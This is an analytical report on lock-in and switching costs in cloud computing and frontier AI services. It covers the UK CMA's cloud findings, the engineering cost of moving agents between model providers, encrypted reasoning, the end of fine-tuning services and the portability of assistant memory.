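Cloud companies have usually charged an egress fee for moving data out of their networks. At 9 cents a gigabyte, for years a common list price, copying out 10 terabytes costs $900. For many companies that is a small part of the cost of switching, and they pay it only once. A company that runs its database in one cloud and its AI tools in another pays the fee every time data crosses between them, so the fee probably discourages using several clouds at once more than it discourages switching. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* attributes to the research firm Gartner an estimate that egress fees make up 10 to 15 per cent of most customers' cloud bills.

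The CMA found that these fees reduced customers' ability to switch clouds or use several, particularly for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. It also found technical barriers. Providers' services have different features and interfaces, staff trained on one cloud lack the skills for another, and data takes time to travel between clouds.

#### Committed-spend discounts

Large cloud customers can get discounts for multi-year spending commitments like those that Anthropic has been seeking. Ofcom, the communications regulator that referred the market to the CMA, worried that these deals encouraged customers to use a single provider, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. If a customer gets 10 per cent off a £10 million bill only by keeping all its work with one provider, moving £2 million of work to a rival would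 cost it the £1 million discount. The rival would have to offer that work at half price for the customer to break even.

The CMA decided that this was not happening to a harmful extent. The agreements were widespread and influenced where customers placed their work, but rivals could compete against them profitably. The CMA reached a similar view on cloud credits, the free usage that providers give to new customers, but warned that credits could become harmful if they grew. These conclusions apply to the discounts the CMA examined, in a market where the main rivals were very large companies. A smaller AI developer might find a similar commitment harder to match.

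#### Microsoft's software licences

Microsoft sells software that many companies run on rented servers, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database. The CMA found that customers were unable or unwilling to give up several of these products, and that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for them than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. AWS and Google passed at least some of the extra cost on to their customers. In most cases, customers also could not use licences they already owned on those clouds. Lock-in to software that some companies had bought years earlier was therefore helping Microsoft win cloud customers.

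#### The replies and what followed

AWS and Microsoft disputed the decision and argued that the market was already competitive. The CMA's investigators had recommended that it consider giving both companies strategic market status, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), its board chose not to open strategic market status investigations for the time being. Instead, it accepted voluntary changes to data-transfer fees and compatibility. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software because it had seen no material progress on licensing. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the board's choice a surprise.

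AWS and Microsoft agreed to let British customers move their data out free when they leave or move even one service, and to give them 180 days to do it, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for data that customers regularly send between clouds, and to build direct connections between their data centres. Microsoft pointed out that it had already abolished the fees worldwide for customers changing clouds, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The EU's Data Act also limits such fees, but IBM planned to offer its at-cost rate to EU customers and not to British ones, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*.

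Cheaper data transfer may not change much. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that ending the fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should address how large providers bundle their products. The CMA seems to agree that fees are only part of the problem. In October 2026 it said that AWS and Microsoft could do more. In November it asked developers about identity and access management, which controls which people and programs can reach what, and about Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines, which should in principle work much the same on any cloud (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

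In October the CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including operating systems, office software and relational databases. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the CMA is looking at whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for a final ruling. More than three years after the cloud investigation began, the licensing terms it criticised have not materially changed.

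### How AI services compare

The table sets frontier AI beside the older products on the features that mattered most in these cases.

| Feature | Mainframes | Databases and business software | Cloud | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own programs depend on one supplier | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily for managed services, less for plain servers | Lightly for simple API use, more for agents |
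| Supplier's system holds the main business records | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely, though assistants now store some |
| Supplier forces customers to convert | Once in a generation | Every decade or two | Seldom | Often, as it retires old models |
| Rivals can do the same job without a rewrite | Only makers of compatible machines | Seldom | For plain servers | For many tasks |
| Capital needed to enter | High | Moderate | Very high | Very high |

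The most important difference is probably that models take ordinary language as input. A company can send the same instructions and contract to Claude and GPT and compare the answers the same afternoon, which no one could do with a payroll program written for an IBM 1400. The company's accounts and customer records also usually stay in its own systems, so it doesn't have to move them when it switches models.

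Frequent model retirements are closer to the mainframe case. Each one requires customers to retest their applications, and they can test a rival's model at the same time with little extra work. Greenstein's results suggest that the provider's advantage then depends on how smoothly its customers can move to its new model. If the new model accepts the same instructions and behaves much as the old one did, most will stay, as the 360's users did. Otherwise, the provider may lose much of its advantage.

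AI may also make conversion easier. The CMA expects coding agents to somewhat reduce the engineering work of changing clouds. The same tools could rewrite programs that companies have kept inside Oracle databases for decades, or adapt a harness from one model to another. None of the older suppliers sold a product that helped customers leave that supplier in this way.

AI services most resemble cloud computing in that a new developer has to spend heavily before its first sale. They become more like Oracle's and SAP's software when an agent keeps its own records, works through a company's permissions system and takes over a process that nobody on the staff still knows how to do. Bundling also extends existing software lock-in to AI, since a company that cannot leave Microsoft's office software may use Copilot even if it would prefer another assistant.

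## What does it cost to move an application from one model to another?

Moving an application that only sends text to a model and reads the answer may take an afternoon. Moving an agent that calls tools and works for hours can take weeks, because its developers have fitted the prompts, tests and harness to one model's behavior. For example, a travel company's support agent might read a customer's message, look up the booking, check the refund rules and draft a reply. To switch the agent to another developer's model, the company has to check each part of the software, and some parts need far more work than others.

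### Request formats and tools

Every provider's API accepts similar inputs, such as instructions, the conversation so far and some settings. Providers format these inputs differently, but OpenAI's older format, Chat Completions, has become a common standard. Many companies that host open-weight models accept it, and Google accepts it alongside its own format, as the examples in Google's *Thought signatures* show. A developer whose application only exchanges text can often change provider by editing the web address, the access key and the model name. Narayanan and Kapur are right that the cost of moving between APIs is minimal for such applications.

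Settings are a little harder to move. Many developers lowered a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to get more consistent answers. Anthropic removed this setting in the API version dated 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead. OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, but the available levels vary even among its own models.

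A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description and a list of inputs. The definition of the travel company's booking lookup would have the same content for all three leading developers. Each developer uses a different layout, but a short script can translate between the layouts.

The rules for using tools are harder to translate. If a Gemini model asks for two lookups at once, the application has to send back both requests followed by both results, because Google's API returns an error if they alternate. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject any request that forces the model to call a tool, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. If the travel company had forced a booking lookup before every reply, it would have to get the same result another way, perhaps by running the lookup itself.

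The shared format also lacks some features of the newest models. OpenAI does not support tool calls through Chat Completions for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers who need them have to use its newer Responses API. A company that kept to Chat Completions so that it could switch providers easily has to give up either the format or tool calls to use these models.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to a company's own systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Without MCP, a company with three AI applications and ten internal systems might need 30 separate connectors. With it, the company needs a server for each system and a client in each application, or 13 pieces of software in total. If the travel company's booking system already has an MCP server, an agent built on another model can use that server without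 a new connector.

Switching models still takes some work when an application uses MCP. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, counts the MCP set-up among the costs of switching, because companies attach credentials and access policies to it. These determine, for instance, whether an agent may issue a refund or only propose one, and staff may have to set them up again for a new agent. MCP also gives a model only a description of each tool, and one model may misinterpret a description that another interpreted correctly.

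Routers such as OpenRouter further reduce the work on formats by taking requests in one format and forwarding them to models from many developers, under one account and one bill. A customer that already uses a router can try a rival's model by changing little more than the model name. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic through OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

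Routers and compatible APIs can lose information that only one provider uses. Gemini 3 models return an encrypted record of their reasoning with a tool call, and Google's API rejects the next request if the application leaves it out. The software company Helix (2026) found that Gemini tool calls through OpenAI-compatible proxies worked the first time, then failed with an unexplained error when the application sent back the result. Helix fixed this by storing the records and putting them back. Gemini 3 tool calls also failed through OpenRouter and Copilot, according to *Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, an engineering note for the Zed code editor. A developer who tested only a single question and answer before switching would have missed both faults.

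### Prompts, tests and caches

The same prompt may work differently on another model. After a year in use, the travel company's prompt may hold dozens of sentences that staff added to correct the old model's mistakes, such as an instruction never to promise a refund date. A new model may not need some of them and may follow others too literally. OpenAI advises developers to give its reasoning models a clear goal, constraints and an output format, without prescribing every step. A long step-by-step prompt written for an older model may therefore need to be shortened as well as reworded.

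Companies rarely publish results from before and after a migration, so it is hard to say how much quality a typical application loses if its prompts stay unchanged. The loss is probably small for a task like sorting emails into five categories and larger when the output has to follow a precise format or a long list of rules.

A company can measure how much performance it would lose by switching models with an evaluation suite, which is a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. The cases and correct answers transfer in full, and they are probably the most useful asset for a company that wants to be able to change providers. The scoring may need work, because a rule that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

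The suite also has to be large enough. Suppose the old model passes 92 per cent of 500 cases and the new one passes 90 per cent. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500)

or about 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. It would take about 1,600 cases for the same gap to reach two standard errors. Comparing the models case by case usually reduces the number needed, but staff still have to read many of the failures to judge whether they matter.

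Moving to another model is easier if a company keeps its own tests and prompts. OpenAI used to host both for its customers but set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for these services. It told customers to move their tests to Promptfoo, an open-source tool, and their prompts into their own code. Customers had to do this work even if they planned to stay with OpenAI, but it should make a later move to a rival easier.

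Prompt caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text. The provider stores a processed copy of that text and charges less to reuse it. The copy can't move to another provider, but it expires quickly anyway, so a customer who switches loses only the savings on conversations already under way. For an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens, if input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs a tenth of that, rereading the history costs 5 cents a step with the cache and 50 cents on the first step with a new provider.

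The ongoing work is arranging requests so that they match the new provider's cache. Anthropic warns, for example, that changing Claude's reasoning settings between requests can make the customer pay full price for the whole prompt again.

### Agent harnesses

The harness is likely to take the most work to move, partly because it has to shorten long histories and recover from errors. Taboga attributes much of the quality of products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to the harness, the permissions and the links to a company's code.

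Developers also train their models to work in particular harnesses. In *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, Mozilla.ai argues that this is why frontier models often do worse in general-purpose harnesses than in their developers' own. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the argument because it is building an open-source tool for managing models from different providers. It gives no figure for the effect of the harness alone.

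A company that builds on a developer's ready-made harness has to adapt when the developer changes or retires it. In a newer version of its Antigravity agent, Google renamed the tool for listing files and added separate tools for searching, which the agent had previously done through shell commands. Google scheduled the older version to close on 5 October 2026. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling agents, to close on 30 November and pointed customers to its programming kit or to agents inside ChatGPT.

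A company's own harness can also break when the model changes. Many harnesses shorten a long conversation by replacing its early messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returns an error if an application sends back a piece of the model's reasoning after editing the messages that came before it. For four other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic offers its own method of shortening conversations, which avoids the error but ties the harness more closely to Claude.

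### Encrypted reasoning

Frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Providers show customers at most a summary, but the model needs the full reasoning at the next step, for example to recall why it looked up a particular booking. The provider can therefore encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer. The customer's software returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

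All three leading developers document a way to carry a model's reasoning through a conversation on their own service. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items, or stores the reasoning on its own servers if the customer allows it. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called the signature, and Google uses thought signatures. When a conversation moves to another provider, the visible messages, tool results and files can move with it, but without the reasoning. Google lets developers bring in tool calls from a model that has no thought signatures, but calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

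Similar limits apply between models from the same developer. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family can reuse each other's reasoning but not that of the GPT-5.5 family, and moving to a less capable model within a family also loses it. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of Claude Opus 5.5, but a conversation that moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses its reasoning. For four of the newest Claude models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, so a customer that moves a running task from Anthropic's API to Amazon's cloud may lose the reasoning even without changing models.

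OpenAI and Anthropic both say these limits are meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says a user could edit a conversation so that Claude decrypted and printed its reasoning, and that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. The explanation is plausible, since the limits also inconvenience customers who move between a developer's own models, but they make it harder to switch providers whatever the motive.

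Losing the model's reasoning partway through a long task can matter a good deal. Mozilla.ai cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With two settings turned on, it scored 38.3 per cent and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and the other shortened long histories automatically, so the gain may not come from the reasoning alone. The test also compares a model with itself, so it doesn't measure what a customer would lose by moving to a rival's model, which would build up its own reasoning.

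The old model can preserve part of its reasoning by writing a handover note with its conclusions and open questions. Reasoning is lost only on tasks already under way, so the travel company could avoid the loss by letting the old model finish the conversations it has started and sending new ones to the rival's model.

Encrypted reasoning is a bigger obstacle to multi-homing within a single task. If one developer's model plans the work and another's carries it out, neither can read the other's reasoning. This will matter more as agents spend days or weeks on the same task.

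### Fine-tuned models

The way providers fine-tune models helps to explain why customers usually cannot take the tuned version with them. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the provider leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned version is

W′ = W + AB

where A and B are two much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1 per cent as many. The provider could give the customer A and B, but they are useless without W, and handing over W would give away the model. With an open-weight model, the customer can have W too.

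The customer can convert its training examples, such as messages paired with staff-approved replies, to another provider's format. Examples that its own staff wrote raise no difficulty, but model-written examples may cause problems because providers' terms restrict the use of outputs. Anthropic prohibits distillation in its usage policy and terms of service, and OpenAI's terms have long barred using outputs to develop competing models. These rules mainly target rival developers, and providers are unlikely to object to a small in-house email classifier. A company that wants to tune a rival's model on thousands of Claude's replies should read the terms first.

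Frontier providers have also cut back their fine-tuning services. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses in 2025 as the "tailored option". On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it did the same to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs.

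Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to tune a replacement. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The tuned weights will be lost, but the training examples can still be used as test cases or included in prompts.

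Google offers fine-tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and the tuned model stays there. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer who apparently ran a tuned model reported that Google's documentation was inconsistent about when the underlying model would be retired. One page listed 20 October 2026 and another listed no date.

Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning. Amazon began letting customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through its cloud in 2024, but Anthropic retired that model on its own platforms in April 2026. A company that depends on fine-tuning now has a strong reason to choose an open-weight model.

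### The cost of staying

Providers retire old models partly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic retired eight models in 2026 and promises at least 60 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. It will shut down GPT-5, released in August 2025, on 11 December 2026. Google also cuts off access to models it retires.

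Customers therefore have to adapt and retest their applications even if they stay, and only the extra cost of moving to a rival discourages them from leaving:

net switching cost = cost of moving to the rival − cost of moving to the successor

Suppose the travel company would need 20 engineer-days to move its agent to a rival's model and 8 to move it to the successor. The days might divide like this:

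| Work | To a rival's model | To the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Request format and tools | 2 | 1 |
| Prompts | 5 | 2 |
| Tests and review of failures | 4 | 2 |
| Caching | 1 | 0 |
| Harness | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

At $1,000 a day, moving to the rival costs $20,000 and moving to the successor costs $8,000, so leaving costs $12,000 more than staying. If the company spends $15,000 a month on the model and the rival would do the same work for 20 per cent less, it saves $3,000 a month by leaving and recovers the $12,000 in four months. If it had just finished moving to the successor, it would face the full $20,000 and need nearly seven months to recover it. A rival therefore has its best chance of winning the company's business shortly before the provider retires the current model.

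The time needed to recover the cost of switching depends heavily on how much the customer spends. With the same engineering costs, a company that spends $1,500 a month would save $300 a month and need 40 months to recover the cost, by which time the rival would probably have retired its model too. A company that spends $150,000 a month would recover it in under two weeks. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to save several million dollars, according to Taboga.

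The saving from switching also has to be measured per task rather than per token, because a model with lower token prices may use more tokens. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at its release in July 2026, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prices were 40 per cent lower for input and 50 per cent lower for output, but Taboga reports that running the same set of benchmarks cost only 29 per cent less. Kimi K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the typical model in the comparison.

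These figures exclude the loss of what an assistant has remembered about its users and the cost of repeating approvals in a regulated firm. On the other hand, a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model has to rebuild its application whether it switches providers or stays, so its net switching cost may be close to zero.

Coding agents could raise or lower the net cost of switching. If they halved the work of both moves, the travel company's net cost would fall to $6,000 and it would break even in two months. But OpenAI already offers a Codex feature that migrates a customer's project to the replacement it recommends. If tools like this halved only the work of moving to the successor, the net cost would rise to $16,000 and the payback time to more than five months.

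## Does an assistant's memory tie its users to one provider?

The travel company's 20 engineer-days don't account for whatever its assistant has learned about its users. Persistent memory means users don't have to explain themselves again, so someone who has built it up for a year loses something by starting over with another provider. How much they lose depends on how the assistant stores the information and whether they can take it with them.

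### What an assistant stores, and who can take it

Suppose a freelance designer tells an assistant that a client, Hartley, has moved a deadline to 12 June and dislikes serif type. The assistant can save the whole conversation and reread it later. It can also split the conversation into passages, turn each into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and retrieve the passages whose vectors are closest to that of a new question. It can write notes, such as "Hartley due mid-June, likes plain type", which are shorter but lose the exact date. Or it can record structured facts in a fixed form, such as "Hartley, deadline, 12 June".

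Commercial assistants mix these methods. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Its older memory system kept a list of separate items, while the newer one continually rewrites a broader summary. The summary probably makes conversation smoother, but it is harder to check and copy.

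Raw conversation history is the easiest part to take. Individuals can download their conversations from both ChatGPT and Claude, although the ChatGPT file can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The notes an assistant keeps about a user are harder to move. The memory summary that ChatGPT shows its users can omit things it remembers. Memories and custom instructions don't transfer even between two personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. Claude shows users its memory in the form the model receives and lets them copy the text. The vectors used to index a user's text are of little use to a provider with a different indexing model, but anyone who has the text can make new ones.

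Employees have fewer options than individuals. Staff on ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans cannot export conversations through their settings. In *Data export not visible and privacy.chatgpt.com keeps cancelling my DL reqs* (F0rkster), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of cancelled export requests, and a reply explained that employers manage the data in company accounts and that requests go through their administrators. On Claude's company plans, only the organisation's primary owner can export data, as 蘇 (2026) notes in *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家*, a practical guide in the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*. Employers have good reason to stop staff from taking these records, but this means an employee who prefers another assistant usually can't move their history to it.

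### A test of moving memory between models

The best evidence on how well memory carries over to another model comes from Goyal and Ray's *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026). They wrote 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training or guess them. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote memories, then answered questions from its own memories and from the other's.

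The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. No model writes the raw history or the passages, so the figures in those rows don't depend on which model came before.

| Form of memory | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 71.2 | 71.2 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
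| Model-written notes | 37.6 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 33.9 |
| Structured facts | 84.6 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Structured facts transferred between models almost perfectly, but notes did not, and the effect depended on which model had written them. Llama did 9.91 points better with Qwen's notes than with its own, while Qwen did 13.28 points worse with Llama's. The main reason seems to be that Qwen took better notes. In a trial with a generous size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5 per cent, even though Llama's were longer.

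These differences compare a model that inherits notes with the same model using notes it wrote itself, whereas a customer deciding whether to leave compares staying with switching. A Llama user who stays gets 37.6 per cent of answers right, and one who moves to Qwen with the old notes gets 33.9 per cent. Someone with no history would find Qwen 9.6 points better than Llama, but the Llama user would find it 3.7 points worse. This is a switching cost in the strict sense, because a past choice has reversed the ranking of the same two products. A Qwen user faces no such cost, since moving to Llama changes the score from 47.2 to 47.5 per cent.

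Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited memories, aiming for at least 90 per cent of the score the new model achieved with its own memory. Rewriting the old notes did not reach this target for any of the 48 histories, in either direction, because the new model could not restore facts that the old one had left out. When also given the raw history, Qwen reached the target for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about 76 cents each. Llama reached it for none, because it always hit its output limit before finishing. Rebuilding the index of passages worked for every history and cost about 1.3 cents.

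A company that moves its document search to a new provider in stages could lose much of the benefit without noticing. In one experiment, replacing an older indexing model with a newer one raised accuracy by 11.9 points when all passages were reindexed, but by only 5 points when half were. The system gave no error message because the old and new vectors had the same length.

Two of the study's four planned tests failed. The researchers had predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance on average after a change of model, and that they would lose at least that much more than structured facts. Both averages were slightly below zero because the gain from switching in one direction cancelled the loss from switching in the other. The other two predictions held: a half-rebuilt index did worse than a complete one, and repairs from raw history beat repairs from notes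 alone. Goyal and Ray fixed the four tests before collecting the main results, but they call this an internal lock on the analysis rather than a full preregistration. They therefore found the split by direction after the predictions about averages had failed, although both effects are several times larger than the margins of error.

The figures may not carry over to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Frontier models are far more capable than the two tested and probably leave much less out of their notes. The researchers also designed the form to fit the structured facts around the events in their histories, an advantage no form could have with the variety of real conversation. All the histories fitted into the models' context windows, but several years of daily use might not. The questions required exact codes, while much of what people want an assistant to remember is looser, such as how blunt to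 be, and a summary may preserve that well enough.

### What the transfer tools carry

Anthropic's tool for importing memories works by copy and paste. The user gives the old assistant a prompt that asks for every stored memory, word for word where possible, and pastes the answer into Claude. Claude then picks out key information and stores it as separate entries. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that the user's first conversation will feel "like your hundredth". But the tool's help page, *Import and export your memory from Claude*, describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

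In the study's terms, this is a transfer of notes without the raw history. The old assistant selects what to list, and Claude then selects from that list. If each step kept 80 per cent of the useful details, 64 per cent would remain. The user cannot easily tell what is missing, because the old assistant may not list everything it can draw on. The promise could still hold for a user's job, tone and regular projects, but it is much less likely to hold for a decision made in the fortieth conversation.

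Google accepts notes in the same way but also accepts raw chat history. Users can upload compressed files of chats from ChatGPT or Claude, up to 5 gigabytes each and five a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The tool works only with personal accounts, and the same help page lists it as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where the law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere. Google's *ICYMI* (2026), a November post, says users can continue their conversations "seamlessly". That is plausible for a single old chat, because the new model can read the full text. Goyal and Ray's simple search retrieved the evidence only about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that finding the right passage among thousands of imported chats is harder.

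OpenAI has concentrated on importing working files. *Import to Codex* describes how to bring instructions, settings, skills (reusable sets of instructions), projects and recent chats from other agents into OpenAI's coding agent. The technology blog KOCPC reported in August 2026 that the ChatGPT desktop app could import from Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the code editor Cursor, including Claude Code's project memories and the last 30 days of chats. The app could also keep some of the imported work up to date automatically, which would make it easier to use two agents side by side.

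For ordinary chats, moving from Claude to ChatGPT takes more work. 蘇 recommends downloading the conversations, having Claude condense them into one file, checking that file by hand and asking ChatGPT to save the useful facts one at a time. 蘇 also suggests telling Claude to record as decisions only what the user agreed to, because a model summarising old chats can mistake its own suggestions for the user's choices. The user keeps the raw history, so a better model could summarise it again later.

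The newsletter essay *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files from other services. Most large providers now want to make it easy to switch to them, as one would expect of competitors. Their tools for leaving are mostly general-purpose downloads, and the new provider does most of the interpreting.

### Memory held by workplace agents

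An agent that works with a whole team can learn things nobody has written down, for example that one supplier always invoices late or that the finance director wants totals before explanations. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and which they regard as perhaps the first release from a major AI company designed to act like a digital worker. They argue that such an agent, once embedded in every team, becomes a store of the organisation's tacit knowledge. Unless someone builds in portability, they argue, the agent is like an employee the company effectively cannot fire, and it creates more lock-in than the worst enterprise software.

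They also expect enterprises to resist this kind of product more than any other. Much of the data that would make an agent hard to replace sits in established systems from companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which they note is an obstacle for the AI developers. This also helps a customer that wants to leave. If the emails, tickets and contracts remain in the customer's own systems, a new agent can read them and rebuild much of the old one's memory, as Qwen did from the raw histories. It can't rebuild corrections that staff gave the old agent in chat or conclusions that the old agent recorded only in its memory.

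Where an assistant's memory is stored may matter more than its size. OpenAI's app can import Claude Code's project memories largely because coding agents keep them in ordinary files on the user's computer. The same notes can be much harder to reach if they are stored on the provider's servers. A company can reduce this risk with little effort by requiring agents to record decisions in the company's own systems and by keeping the transcripts, although stored transcripts create privacy and security duties.

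In a letter published under the name Interoperable Context (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion commit to common standards that would let customers reuse instructions, skills and documents with any agent. Anthropic and Google did not sign it. The signatories also accept that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one agent or platform. There are privacy reasons for these exceptions, since an assistant's memory can include other people's emails. But they cover what makes an assistant hard to leave, whereas instructions and documents were already fairly easy to copy.

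### Attachment to a model's manner

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected that the new model was colder, and some described the change as losing a companion. They campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again.

The protesters still had their accounts, chat histories and saved memories, so their attachment to GPT-4o's manner was separate from memory. They could not take that manner to a competitor because only OpenAI had the model's parameters. At most, they could ask another assistant to imitate its warmth.

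This kind of attachment ties a user to one model, and to its provider only while the provider keeps that model running. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it gave its most attached customers a reason to consider other providers, much as IBM did when it made owners of the 1400 series convert their programs. It is unclear how many left. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose it, so the share among them was higher, at about 2 per cent if one user in twenty paid.

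Few users stay with a provider because they are attached to its model, though those who do are probably loyal. Attachment could hold far more people if providers learned to keep a model's manner consistent from one version to the next, because users would then never face a change that prompts them to reconsider.

### The claim that memory concentrates markets

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025), an essay, makes the boldest argument about memory, calling it the "most potent lock-in mechanism so far created". Brcic argues that an assistant's usefulness grows faster than the number of facts it knows, because it can combine them. The essay compares this with Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value depends on the number of possible connections. For example, 100 facts form 4,950 pairs, while 200 facts form 19,900. Brcic expects this to lead to a winner-take-all market.

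If the value of an assistant's memory depends on the number of pairs of facts it holds, an incomplete export loses more value than the share of missing facts suggests. A user who brings 65 of 100 facts to a new assistant brings only 2,080 of the 4,950 pairs, or 42 per cent. Someone who divides their work between two assistants, each with 50 of the facts, has 2,450 pairs, about half as many as with one assistant. Memory might then discourage multi-homing as well as switching. But most pairs of facts are useless together, such as a taste in typefaces and a dentist's address. Brcic does not measure how value grows with memory and leaves this to future work.

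The argument that loyal users lead to a single winner is also weak. Brcic calls the mechanism a network effect, but in Farrell and Klemperer's terms it is a switching cost, since one user's memory does not make the assistant better for anyone else. A person choosing a first assistant has no memories anywhere and gains nothing directly from the leader's large installed base. One user's memory could benefit others if providers trained their models on what users tell them. OpenAI may do this with personal accounts unless the user turns the setting off. Google does it with imported chats too, so a user who uploads ChatGPT conversations to Gemini also gives Google some of OpenAI's data advantage.

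Memory also goes out of date. Suppose the designer's stored memory is worth $5 a month, and a tenth of it becomes useless each month as projects end. Starting afresh with another assistant costs $5 in the first month, $4.50 in the second and so on, which adds up to $50. In general the loss is

V(1 − p)/d

where V is the monthly value of the memory, p is the share that survives the move and d is the share that goes out of date each month. If an import tool preserves 60 per cent, the loss falls to $20, the price of one month's subscription. For facts about health or family, only 1 per cent might go out of date each month, and the loss would be $500 without the import tool and $200 with it.

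People who confide in an assistant about their lives would therefore be harder to win away than people who use it for short projects. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) define memory power asymmetry as the imbalance of power that arises when one side of a relationship can record and recall its history far better than the other. They make the related prediction, which they have not tested, that this asymmetry matters most in long, high-stakes relationships that span several parts of a person's life. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a denied loan, and the company cites archived conversations that the customer has no copy of. Being able to export the raw history would help that customer even if they stayed with the same provider. Switching providers does not delete the old provider's copy, and in ChatGPT a user may have to delete chats,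 saved memories and files separately.

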